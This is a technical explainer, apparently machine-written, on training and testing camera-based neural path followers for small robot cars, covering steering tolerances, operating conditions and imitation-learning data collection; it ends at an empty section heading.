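# Camera-based path following for small robots: training, testing and safety assurance under changing light and tracks

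## How a camera image becomes a steering command

Camera-based path following means keeping a robot on a lane, a taped line or a printed track using pictures from a camera it carries. The simplest modern form uses one forward-facing camera and one neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a computer fits to examples. For each picture, the network outputs one or two numbers, which a short piece of ordinary code converts into steering or wheel movements. Training a network to produce continuous numbers from pictures, rather than categories such as "stop sign", is called image regression.

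Students and hobbyists build such robots for a few hundred dollars, and engineers have tried the same design on cars and taxiing aircraft. The program contains no explicit definition of a lane. Its weights encode whatever image features helped predict the steering commands in training, possibly including shadows and floor patterns, so a change in lighting or track layout can alter the steering in ways the builders did not anticipate. Much of the work of preparing such a robot for use is finding out how large those changes are before it drives on its own.

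### Once round the loop

The main program of DeepPicar, a model car with about $70 worth of parts, repeats just five steps: read a frame from the camera, shrink it to 200 by 66 pixels, run the network, send the resulting angle to the steering motor, and wait for the next period (Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues, 2017, *DeepPicar*). The car has moved by the time the camera captures the next frame, so the network's output helps determine its next input. A steering error that would be harmless in a single frame puts the camera in a slightly worse position for the next one, and the following outputs either correct the drift or add to it.

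On a Raspberry Pi 3, a $35 computer, one pass of DeepPicar's program took 22.9 milliseconds on average, including 18.5 for the network. Computing is only part of the delay. The camera and motor of an early prototype added as much as 300 milliseconds, which made it steer worse. In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) measured the whole interval from image capture to wheel movement on a miniature car that streams its pictures to a separate computer. The median was 59.5 milliseconds, and one pass in twenty took longer than 118.7. They capped the car's speed at 0.15 metres per second, at which it travels about 1 cm in the median delay and nearly 2 cm in 118.7 milliseconds. At 0.7 metres per second, the highest speed they configured, it would travel about 4 and 8 cm.

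Much of a camera image has nothing to do with the road, so it is cropped before it reaches the network. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) cut the image off at the horizon and reduce the rest to 209 by 65 pixels. Later steps cannot recover anything the lens or the crop leaves out. Couto and colleagues ran the same network with a 58-degree lens and a 120-degree lens in a simulated copy of their track. Mean cross-track error, the sideways distance between the vehicle's centre and the centre of the path, fell from 35.6 cm to 3.3 cm with the wider lens.

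The network is usually convolutional. To a computer the image is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, say five by five, across this grid, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. This produces a new grid, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a dark-to-light edge. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so it needs few of them. A simple function then replaces negative values with zero, and the next layer slides its own windows over the new grids, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated shapes. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that every value feeds every unit, and they reduce the last grids to one or two numbers. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to lower the mean squared error, which is the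 average squared difference between the network's output and the label, the answer recorded for that image. The smaller of Couto and colleagues' two networks has 94,882 weights, and DeepPicar's has about 250,000.

### What the network should output

The most direct choice is for the network to output a steering angle. Labels take little extra work to collect, because the computer logs the steering command with each image while a person drives. The controller, the code between the network and the wheels, can be very simple. DeepPicar's controller only rounds the angle to 30 degrees left, straight ahead or 30 degrees right, because its toy chassis has no other steering positions. The drawback is that a person looking at a picture of a track cannot tell whether the right angle was 6 degrees or 9. Bojarski and colleagues (2020) also point out that the steering angle alone does not determine the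 car's path, which depends on the car's geometry and dynamics, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road as well.

A path point is the x, y position in the image that the robot should drive towards. Someone has to mark it by clicking on every training image, which takes judgement. *Road Following*, a laboratory course at United Arab Emirates University, tells students to put the point as far along the path as the robot could safely travel in a straight line, which means near the horizon on a straight and much closer on a sharp bend. Anyone can check the output by eye by drawing it as a dot on the live picture and seeing whether it lies on the path. But a path point leaves more work for the controller, which must convert a position in the image into wheel speeds and has to be tuned.

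The network can also estimate the vehicle's position relative to the path, as a cross-track error (the sideways distance from the path) and a heading error (the angle between the vehicle's direction and the path's). *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines both for an aircraft on a runway, measuring from the centreline to the long axis of the fuselage. Labelling images with these errors requires a known position for every image. A simulator supplies this exactly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes placing a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, at random spots on a simulated taxiway and saving the camera image from each. Labelling takes considerable work on a physical track. To recover positions in metres, Couto and colleagues had an operator align each run with a map, and they scored only runs with at least ten hand-placed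 anchor points. A person can't reliably read an offset of 12 cm or an angle of 4 degrees from a photograph, but can measure both on the floor with a ruler and protractor.

Position estimates also make faults easier to trace. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a network estimates the two errors and a handwritten controller steers. In many simulated runs, the aircraft failed to settle near the centreline. The researchers repeated those runs using the true values instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then settled near the centreline every time, so the fault lay in the network. This test cannot be done on a network that goes straight from image to steering, because it has no intermediate estimates to replace.

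The controller needs the heading as well as the offset. A robot that steers on cross-track error alone wanders from side to side and fails altogether at speed, as *Fast line-following robots* (2018) demonstrates with a small simulation. The reason, which e-Yantra's *p controller* sets out, is that steering changes the heading gradually. When the robot reaches the line it is still pointing across it, and it overshoots. A steering law for the taxiing aircraft, given in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), adds the missing term:

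φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the cross-track position in metres, θ the heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. If an aircraft is 3 m to one side of the centreline and points back towards it at 5 degrees, the two terms are −2.22 and +2.20. They nearly cancel, so the wheel stays almost straight, which is right because the aircraft is already returning to the centreline.

The possible outputs are closely related. On a straight path, a target a distance d ahead appears at an angle of roughly p/d + θ from the vehicle's nose (with angles in radians), so a single path point combines offset and heading. By this formula, the taxiing law is equivalent to steering gently towards a point about 34 m down the runway. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) merges a law of this kind with the network's last layer, since both are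 linear, which turns a network that outputs position into one that outputs rudder commands.

At a fork, left and right may both be correct, and none of the three outputs indicates which to take. Couto and colleagues therefore give their network a second input, a command to follow the lane, turn left or turn right.

### JetBot, JetRacer and Donkey Car

Several open platforms package the loop for beginners. JetBot is a robot built around NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, and its parts cost less than $250. It has no steering axle and turns by running one wheel faster than the other. Its network outputs a point on the path. NVIDIA's *JetRacer* puts the same computer in a model racing car. GitHub user wonka80's copy of the *JetRacer* build instructions covers a 1/18-scale chassis and a faster 1/10-scale one. JetRacer's controller is simpler than JetBot's. It scales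 the network's output by a steering gain, according to Waveshare's *JetRacer AI Kit Tutorial IV*.

Donkey Car is a Python program for radio-controlled cars, usually with a Raspberry Pi on board. Donkeycar's *About Donkey* puts the cost of the parts at $250 to $300. Donkeycar's *Keras Parts* lists several networks. The "linear" network has one output for steering and one for throttle, both unbounded. The "categorical" network divides steering into fixed bins and gives each a score. The scores show how the network's confidence is spread across the bins, but the bins limit which steering angles it can choose.

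These small path followers are used today in teaching, research and amateur racing. High schools and universities run Donkey Cars, and owners race them on real and simulated tracks. In the Emirates course, students train a JetBot on 100 to 150 images. The Duckiebot, a similar camera robot that began at MIT in 2016, is used in more than 45 countries, according to NVIDIA's *Get Your AI in Gear with a JetBot AI Robot Kit*.

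### The JetBot steering rule

JetBot's *Road Following* sends the user through a series of notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, and the last of them drives the robot. The network in it is ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that its designers made for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories; JetBot replaces the final layer with two outputs, x and y. Both run from −1 to 1 across the image, with x growing to the right and y growing downwards. The notebook then computes, for each frame:

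1. a forward distance, y′ = (0.5 − y) / 2
2. an angle from straight ahead, a = atan2(x, y′), in radians
3. a steering value, s = Kp × a + Kd × (a − previous a) + bias
4. wheel speeds, left = speed + s and right = speed − s, each limited to the range 0 to 1

Step 3 is a proportional-derivative controller. The first term steers in proportion to the angle, the second responds to how fast the angle is changing, and the bias corrects a robot that pulls to one side. The UAEU course describes a simpler version that applies proportional control to x alone, while the notebook's rule uses both coordinates.

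Suppose the image is 224 pixels square and the network puts the point at column 140, row 84. Then x = (140 − 112)/112 = 0.25 and y = (84 − 112)/112 = −0.25. The forward distance is 0.375 and the angle is atan2(0.25, 0.375) = 0.588 radians, or 34 degrees to the right. With Kp = 0.2, Kd = 0.1, no bias and a previous angle of 0.500, the steering value is 0.118 + 0.009 = 0.126. At a speed setting of 0.3, the left wheel gets 0.43 of full power and the right wheel 0.17, so the robot turns right. If the turn moves the point to x = 0.10 at the same height in the next frame, the angle drops to 0.261. The proportional term alone would give 0.052, but the derivative term is now −0.033, so the steering value falls to 0.019. The derivative term thus straightens the robot before it reaches the line, as heading error does in the taxiing law.

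The rule computes the angle in step 2 from image coordinates without correcting for perspective, so it differs from the angle on the floor, and anyone who tilts or moves the camera may have to tune the gains again. The angle is also much more sensitive to errors in near points than in far ones. On a straight track with the true point in the centre, an error of 0.05 in x, under six pixels, produces an angle of 8 degrees when y′ is 0.375 and 22 degrees when y′ is 0.125. How much of this error the robot can tolerate without leaving its lane depends on the lane's width and the robot's speed.

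A person sets the robot's speed with a slider. The rule does not reduce this speed when the image is dark or unlike anything in the training set, so the robot keeps driving towards whatever point the network outputs.

### From ALVINN to PilotNet

In 1989, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a network with 29 hidden units that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a 30 by 32 pixel video image and a coarse laser range image as input. Each of its 45 direction outputs represented a different curvature, and the correct output was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures with varied lighting. The van then followed a 400 metre path through woods at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. At forks, it tended to swing between the two branches.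 *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver's responses in under five minutes.

In 2004, a project called DAVE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, applied the approach to a radio-controlled car. The car averaged about 20 metres between crashes in cluttered surroundings and tended to drive towards the sun when it was low. NVIDIA later built a successor, DAVE-2, for public roads. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it on human steering from a collection of about 72 hours of driving. They labelled the images with one divided by the turning radius, because this value does not depend on the car's geometry and passes smoothly through zero on a straight road. On a typical local drive, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting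 lane changes and turns between roads. DeepPicar is a small copy of this system.

DAVE-2 became PilotNet, and later versions of PilotNet output a three-dimensional trajectory relative to the car instead of a steering angle. A separate controller follows this trajectory. A steering angle leaves the path undetermined, does not show where the car will be in a few seconds, and is hard to combine with an obstacle detector. By mid-2020, PilotNet steered an average of about 500 km on highways between human takeovers. Bojarski and colleagues (2020) still recommend using it as one component in a system with other sensors and maps.

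They also report problems with a car they had tuned for a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. They had used recordings made on the course during rainy weather, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. When the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course, the car stopped keeping to its lanes, and the team had to retrain the network on site with pictures of the new conditions.

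### Terms for testing and assurance

The Las Vegas case was an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a vehicle's camera captures in use and the images its builders trained it on.

An offline test runs the network on recorded images and compares its outputs with the labels. In a closed-loop test, the network's output moves a real or simulated vehicle, which determines the next image. The two tests can rank networks differently. Couto and colleagues chose among versions of one network by how well each drove the simulated track, because the version with the lowest error on held-out recordings did not drive best.

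Verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every case in a declared set, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* aims to prove that the taxiing aircraft never leaves the runway and that the controller guides it towards the middle.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a JetBot, that use might be driving on one classroom floor under its ceiling lights at one speed setting. Engineers call the declared range of light, track, surface and speed the operating conditions, and the term in standards is "operational design domain".

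## How much error the robot can tolerate

Testing a network against "stay on the path" requires a numerical limit, which two short calculations provide. The first converts the lane width into the distance the vehicle may drift sideways, and the second converts that distance into a steering error.

### From lane width to steering error

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, require that no part of the vehicle leaves its lane. A vehicle in the middle of the lane has equal room on both sides, so:

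cross-track allowance = (lane width − vehicle width) / 2

The vehicle is a Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors and the lane is 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.668 m on each side when the car is centered.

The second calculation uses the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that neither slips (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). A vehicle with speed v, steering angle δ and wheelbase L (the distance between the axles) changes its heading at a rate of (v/L) tan δ. For small angles in radians, this is close to vδ/L.

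Suppose the network steers too far to one side by a constant amount Δδ. After t seconds the heading is wrong by vΔδt/L, and the car is moving sideways at v times that angle. The sideways speed grows steadily from zero, so after T seconds the offset is:

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

Setting y equal to the allowance and solving for Δδ gives the steering tolerance, the largest sustained steering error that keeps the vehicle inside its lane for T seconds:

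Δδ = 2L × allowance / (v²T²)

The Tesla has a wheelbase of 3.005 m and drives at 8.94 m/s (20 mph), and Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds. The tolerance is 4.015/273.6 = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. Their network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the test threshold is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

T is how long an error lasts before the network steers the car back, and it is the hardest of these quantities to justify. The camera takes new pictures as the car drifts, and the network usually corrects the error eventually. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on a simulated highway, from the steering bias at which the car began to leave the lane, and then used the same value on a second road. Because the tolerance is inversely proportional to T squared, halving T would have quadrupled the tolerance.

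### The same calculation for a 1:16 car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16 Donkey Car on a track 52 cm wide and 11 m long, at up to 1.4 m/s and with 25 degrees of steering each way. I assume the car has the dimensions of the Magnet, the chassis of the first standard Donkey build. According to Donkeycar's *Supported cars*, the Magnet is the same as the HSP 94186 model truck, which the retailer Hobbyland lists as 216 mm wide with a wheelbase of 174 mm. This leaves an allowance of 15.2 cm on each side. If T is 1 second, or about 21 camera frames, the tolerance at top speed is (2 × 0.174 × 0.152)/1.4² = 0.0270 radians.

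| | Simulated Tesla | 1:16 car |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.5 m | 0.52 m |
| Vehicle width | 2.164 m | 0.216 m |
| Cross-track allowance | 0.668 m | 0.152 m |
| Wheelbase | 3.005 m | 0.174 m |
| Speed | 8.94 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| T | 1.85 s (fitted) | 1 s (assumed) |
| Steering tolerance | 0.84° | 1.5° |
| Full steering | 70° | 25° |
| Tolerance as a fraction of full steering | 0.0120 | 0.062 |

With the Tesla's T of 1.85 seconds, the small car's tolerance would be 0.45 degrees. A builder can measure T instead of assuming it by adding a constant bias to the steering command and increasing the bias until the car leaves its lane. If the car first left its lane at a bias of 3 degrees, T would be 0.72 seconds.

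The fraction in the last row is meaningless until someone measures the car's full steering angle. Steering motors on small cars accept a number from −1 to 1, and *DART* (2024) describes how to find the angle that each value produces. Stocco and colleagues calibrated their steering motor so that pulse settings of 280 and 480 gave 25 degrees right and left. At four units per degree, a steering linkage set six units (1.5 degrees) off centre could use up the whole tolerance before the network made any error.

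### When the formula is too generous

The formula describes a constant error. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, point out that tiny errors can take a car off its path if they are all in the same direction, and that ordinary training barely penalises them. A network that steers 1.5 degrees too far left in every frame takes the 1:16 car to the edge of its lane in a second. A network that alternates between 1.5 degrees too far left and too far right keeps the car almost straight, yet has the same mean squared error.

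For this reason Ghalan and colleagues compare the tolerance with the average error along the road. When they used the single worst frame instead, they rejected networks that drove cleanly. But in an average over a whole lap, a leftward bias in one bend can cancel a rightward bias in another. Averaging over each stretch of T seconds would match the derivation more closely.

The small-angle approximations introduce little error. By the end of T, the Tesla has turned 4.6 degrees away from the lane and the 1:16 car about 12, and at 12 degrees the approximation is still within 1%. The larger problem is that a turned car takes up more width. The truck is 251 mm long, so if it overhangs both axles equally, its front bumper is 21 cm ahead of the rear axle, and 12 degrees of heading error moves the front corner 4.6 cm further out. Allowing for this lowers the tolerance from 1.5 degrees to about 1.2.

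The derivation also assumes that the car starts centred and pointing along the lane. A car that starts 5 cm to one side has a third less tolerance in that direction.

Constant speed is harder to maintain on a real floor than in a simulator. The Donkey Car that Tampuu and colleagues used has no wheel sensors. Its speed at a given throttle setting changed as the battery drained and the motors warmed up, so they kept adjusting the throttle to hold the lap time. If the car runs 10% faster than planned, its tolerance falls by 17%. The no-slip assumption is reasonable at low speed, where *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicle Exploration Without A-Priori Maps* (2023) describes the bicycle model as accurate, but it fails if the tyres slide on a dusty floor.

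For robots without a steering axle, such as the JetBot, the quantity to limit is the error in the turn rate, Δω, and the offset becomes vT²Δω/2.

If a network estimates position, a constant error shifts the line the vehicle settles on. A robot whose cross-track estimate is always 10 cm out drives 10 cm from the centre, so the largest constant error it can tolerate equals the allowance. A constant heading error also shifts the vehicle. Under the taxiing law in the previous section, a heading estimate that is always 1 degree out makes the aircraft settle about 0.6 m from the centreline (0.44/0.74).

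### How speed and delay use up the margin

If T stays the same, doubling the 1:16 car's speed to 2.8 m/s cuts its tolerance to a quarter, about 0.4 degrees. But some errors last for a fixed distance, not a fixed time. A one-metre patch of glare, for example, may cause the network to steer wrongly for that whole metre. Because vT is the distance travelled, the speed then cancels out of the formula, and a 3-degree steering error over that metre uses up the full 15.2 cm however slowly the car drives.

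Delay adds to the error because the car acts on an old picture. Tampuu and colleagues multiply delay by speed to get the distance the car travels before each command arrives. At 1.4 m/s, the car travels 8.3 cm during the median delay measured by Couto and colleagues, and more than 16.6 cm in the slowest 5% of passes. A car that starts a 90-degree bend 8.3 cm late, but otherwise turns perfectly, ends up 8.3 cm outside its path, which is more than half the allowance. A car that starts 16.6 cm late leaves the lane. Real cars often do better because the network can correct during the bend and the people who recorded the training data turned in early.

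A faster computer removes only part of the delay. In *TEACar*, Zhang, Ruyle and colleagues (2026) ran three steering networks on a Donkey Car with a Jetson Nano and on their own small car, which has a newer processor. The networks took 12.4 to 16.7 milliseconds on the Donkey Car and 1.8 to 2.8 milliseconds on the newer processor. At 1.4 m/s, a car with the newer processor would travel 1.5 to 2 cm less while the network runs, but it would still cover 4.7 cm between pictures because the camera took 30 a second.

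Slowing down lets the robot tolerate more error, but it can also make the network steer worse. Tampuu and colleagues found that networks trained on fast driving could not drive slowly, and that those trained on slow driving could not drive fast. A fast driver has to turn earlier, so the correct steering angle for the same image depends on speed. A network that outputs steering therefore needs a minimum speed as well as a maximum.

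### Writing down the operating conditions

Nobody can check whether today's light is within range if the range is described only as "normal classroom lighting". ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025) covers tests of robotic and autonomous systems. According to DIN Media, which sells the practice, its headings include lighting, ground surface and boundaries. Each condition can be static, dynamic or transitional, so a room with changing sunlight needs a different entry from one with the blinds shut. For road vehicles, ISO (2023) also has a clause on illumination.

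The table below shows how a builder might declare conditions for the 1:16 car. The top speed and battery voltage come from Stocco and colleagues, and the other values are illustrative.

| Condition | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminance (light falling on a surface) | Lux meter on the floor, every metre along the path | 300 to 600 lux |
| Light direction | Angle of each lamp or window above the horizontal, and its bearing from the track | Ceiling lamps only, blinds closed |
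| Colour temperature | Colour meter or lamp label, in kelvin | 3,500 to 4,500 K |
| Shadows | Lux on the dark side of an edge divided by lux on the lit side | No ratio below 0.5 on the path |
| Smallest curve radius | Tape measure, to the centre of the path | 60 cm |
| Marking width | Ruler | 1.8 to 2.2 cm |
| Surface gloss | Gloss meter at 60 degrees | Below 10 gloss units |
| Speed | Lap time over a known distance | 1.2 to 1.4 m/s |
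| Battery | Voltmeter | At least 11.8 V |

Some of these entries interact. For example, a glossy floor can reflect a lamp into the lens, and the 2019 edition of the ASTM International practice counts light from a highly reflective surface as direct light. A lux reading at the floor does not capture this, so it is worth recording a second reading at the camera, facing the same way as the lens.

The curve radius has to suit the car as well as the network. With 25 degrees of steering and a 174 mm wheelbase, the 1:16 car cannot turn tighter than a 37 cm radius at its rear axle. A 60 cm bend takes about 16 degrees of steering and leaves about 9 degrees for corrections. The front outer corner also swings about 3 cm wider than on a straight, which reduces the allowance from 15.2 to about 12 cm.

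Marking width matters if the track is a scale model of a road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) scales a 16 cm marking on a 360 cm wide street down to 2 cm on a 45 cm wide miniature road. Ordinary 5 cm tape on that miniature road would represent a 40 cm marking.

### Grades of failure

A test record needs to distinguish a car that briefly puts a wheel over the line from one that drives into a wall, although both break the lane limit. Stocco and colleagues give each lap a severity score based on three outcomes: success scores 0, an excursion from which the car recovers and completes the track scores 2 to 6, and a departure from which it does not recover scores 11 to 15. Within each range, failures earlier in the lap score higher.

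The score measures how much of the track the car managed, so it is useful for comparing networks on one track. It is a poor guide to danger because the same crash scores 15 in the first sector and 11 in the last. The depth and duration of an excursion better indicate how dangerous it was, and a builder can log both.

How much error the car can tolerate also depends on the threshold for failure. Stocco and colleagues count the car as off the road only when its centre is more than 26 cm, half the track's width, from the middle of the track. Under the 15.2 cm allowance, the same car fails as soon as its outer wheels reach the edge. A lap that passes the first rule may therefore include stretches where the side of the car is more than 10 cm outside the track.

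The harm a departure does depends on the vehicle's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. The truck in the worked example weighs 1.05 kg, so at 1.4 m/s it has about 1 joule, the energy it would gain in a 10 cm fall. Hobbyland advertises a top speed above 50 km/h for the same truck. At 50 km/h it has about 100 joules, the energy of a fall of nearly 10 m, so a throttle fault could raise its energy a hundredfold. A 1,800 kg road car at the Tesla's 8.94 m/s has about 72,000 joules.

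Donkeycar's *How to Build a Donkey®* warns that 1:16 cars are heavy enough to damage themselves or something else in a crash, and recommends slower, lighter 1:28 cars for homes. Zhang and colleagues dropped their 1.25 kg car from 1 m three times and found no damage. The car would have landed at about 4.4 m/s, three times the speed in the worked example, but a drop test doesn't measure damage to whatever a car hits.

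The tolerable error also depends on the robot's surroundings. A 1:16 car that leaves its track on an empty floor may roll to a stop against a wall, but on a table 75 cm high it falls and lands at about 4 m/s. Each failure record should therefore include the car's speed as it left the lane and what lay beyond the lane.

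## Collecting images and training the network

The 1:16 car can tolerate a sustained steering error of about 1.5 degrees, and it has to stay within that limit at the edge of the lane as well as in the middle. Whether it does depends largely on which images the builder collects and how the builder labels them. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the camera, the crop and the speed setting, and leave them alone afterwards.
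2. Collect labelled images from the middle of the path and from positions to either side of it.
3. Delete the mistakes.
4. Set some whole runs aside for validation, which means measuring the network's error on images that play no part in adjusting its weights.
5. Train the network and keep several versions with low validation error.
6. Copy them to the robot, drive slowly, and collect more images wherever it steers badly.

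Moving the camera or changing the image crop after training can make the robot drive poorly. *A controlled investigation of behaviorally-cloned deep neural network behaviors* (Teti, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes a full-size car, built by Toromanoff and colleagues, that drove poorly until they corrected for the camera's calibration. Donkey Car's software can crop or mask parts of the image, and the settings must be identical on the training computer and the car, according to Donkeycar's *Train an autopilot with Keras*.

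### Clicked points and recorded steering

A JetBot user places the robot by hand, clicks the path point on the live picture, and moves the robot to the next position. In the Swedish thesis *Självkörande autonom bil i miniformat*, Bäckman (2021) did this with a JetRacer on a grey plastic mat marked with a track. Each click saved a 224 by 224 pixel image with the point's coordinates in the file name, so a file beginning 149_107 has its point at column 149, row 107. Bäckman first trained the network after about 20 images. From then on, the live picture also showed the point the network predicted, which made errors visible before the car drove. The car drove best with up to about 100 images and ten passes through them. Training on the Jetson Nano had become slow by then, so more images might still have helped.

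A Donkey Car builder collects training data by driving the car instead of clicking. The car's computer stores the picture, steering and throttle values 20 times a second. Donkeycar's *Create an Autopilot* recommends collecting about 10,000 of these records, which takes a little over eight minutes. After a crash, the driver presses a button to delete the last 100 records, which cover five seconds. The guide also advises driving as consistently as possible, for example by capping the throttle at a speed the car can hold around almost the whole track.

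Other projects that record a driver have used similar numbers of images. Moraes, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 on each of two simulated Donkey Car tracks for *Mini Autonomous Car Driving based on 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, and Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 for TEACar, their 1/14-scale car.

| Project | Label | Images | Positions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
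| JetRacer (Bäckman) | Clicked point | Up to about 100 | Car placed by hand, with a few trial images from off course |
| Donkey Car instructions | Recorded steering | 5,000 to 20,000 | 10 to 20 consistent laps, mistakes erased |
| TEACar (Zhang and colleagues) | Recorded steering | 10,000 | Driver follows an orange centre line, anticlockwise only |
| Simulated Donkey Car (Moraes and colleagues) | Recorded steering | 10,062 and 10,054 | Joystick driving on each track |
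| Indoor racetrack (Teti and colleagues) | Recorded actions | About 250,000 | Several drivers with different styles, one direction |

Recording produces a hundred times as many images as clicking, but most of them nearly repeat the one before, because a car that drives at 1.4 m/s and stores 20 pictures a second moves only 7 cm between them. Someone placing a robot by hand can make every image different. JetBot's network can also learn from fewer images because it starts with weights that its designers fitted to a large photograph collection, so its early layers already respond to edges and textures.

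Clicking also makes it easier to label images taken off the centre of the path. The user sets the robot down near the edge, turns it a little, and clicks where it should go, without having to drive there. Unlike the correct steering angle, the path point doesn't depend on speed. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) uses the same type of label, marking the centre of the path for a JetBot that drives on LEGO roads.

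The drawback is that the controller needs tuning. When Bäckman's car turned too little in a bend, the steering gain might have been too low or the network might have put the point in the wrong place, and for a while Bäckman had to adjust both. One easy check was to hold the car a centimetre above the mat, rotate it, and watch whether the front wheels turned to follow the track.

### Why recordings of good driving are not enough

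If a driver keeps the car within 2 cm of the centre for 20 laps, every training image shows the track from within that range. If a small steering error later takes the car 5 cm off centre, the camera captures an image unlike any in the training set. The network still outputs a steering value, but it has not been trained to steer back from that position.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived an upper bound on the expected number of mistakes in a run. Let ε be the probability that the network makes a mistake on an image from the expert's own driving, and let T be the number of frames in the run. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and the network makes a mistake on every remaining frame. The first mistake can happen on any of the T frames, with probability at most ε on each, and leads to at most T mistakes in all.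 The expected total is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε.

A one-minute run at 20 frames a second has 1,200 frames. At one mistake per 10,000 frames, a car would make 0.12 mistakes on average if its mistakes did not affect later images. The bound is 144 mistakes. In a two-minute run, the average doubles to 0.24 and the bound quadruples to 576.

This is a worst case, though some problems reach it. A path follower usually does better, because a picture taken 5 cm off centre still resembles one taken at 2 cm, so the network often steers in roughly the right direction. But more laps of the same kind do not remove the weakness. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. Training on more laps by a human expert did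 not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake.

The T²ε calculation also suits steering angles poorly because it counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. This makes sense for a choice between left and right, but it also counts an output of 6.01 degrees as a mistake when the driver chose 6.00. As a result, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

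*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyses continuous outputs directly, and its result is worse. It constructs control problems where, although disturbances die away by themselves and the expert acts smoothly, the error in use of any smooth network with a single fixed output per input can exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings but need different control, so whatever the network learns, it destabilises one of them.

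These systems are deliberately difficult, and nobody has shown that a slow car on a classroom floor behaves like one. For a builder, the more useful result is Simchowitz and colleagues' proof that ordinary training limits the growth of error if the expert steadies the vehicle and the recordings are spread widely enough over its possible states. The range of states the images cover can therefore matter more than the number of images.

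*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) responds to the exponential result by looking beyond the learning procedure. In action chunking, the network outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before using a new image. It reduced the build-up of error in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, who tried chunks of four and eight actions. At 20 actions a second, the 1:16 car would drive 56 cm during a chunk of eight without using a new image, which is more than the width of the track. Collecting more varied images does not increase the distance the car drives between images.

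### Letting the network choose where to collect

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects images from the places the robot reaches when the network drives. First, an expert drives and the builder trains a network on the recordings. The network then drives while the computer saves the images, and the expert labels each one with the action they would have taken. The builder adds these to all the earlier images, trains again, and repeats the process, finally keeping the network that does best in validation. Early networks can drive so badly that they fill the dataset with useless views, so the expert may take control part of the time in the first few rounds.

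The guarantee of Ross and colleagues depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the network errs with probability ε on the images it sees when it drives the car itself, its expected extra cost is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the run length T. If the expert can always bring the car back to normal within two seconds, or 40 frames, then u is at most 40, and the bound for the one-minute run above is 40 × 1,200 × 0.0001 = 4.8, instead of 144.

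Two conditions limit this improvement. If the car drives off a table, the expert cannot recover it, so u is as large as the rest of the run and the bound is quadratic again. The error ε may also well be higher than on the expert's own laps, because it now covers a wider range of images, including awkward ones near the edge.

In the kart experiment, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random among the programs from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The program was simple, a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25 by 19 pixel image, so the improvement came from the choice of images. The experiment used one track in one game, and the kart drove at a fixed speed.

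Teti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pan and colleagues tested networks on a small physical car in one-minute runs round an oval dirt track. Networks trained with DAgger completed every run, and networks trained only on recorded driving did significantly worse.

Labelling for DAgger is difficult on a Donkey Car because the expert has to move a joystick as if driving while the car does something else, and gets no feedback from the movements. Clicking a path point on a saved picture is much easier because the correct point does not depend on who was steering. Bäckman's method was an informal version of this. The car tended to run close to the same edge at the same place on every lap, and more training on that stretch usually fixed the problem but sometimes made the steering worse.

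### Shifted views and recorded recoveries

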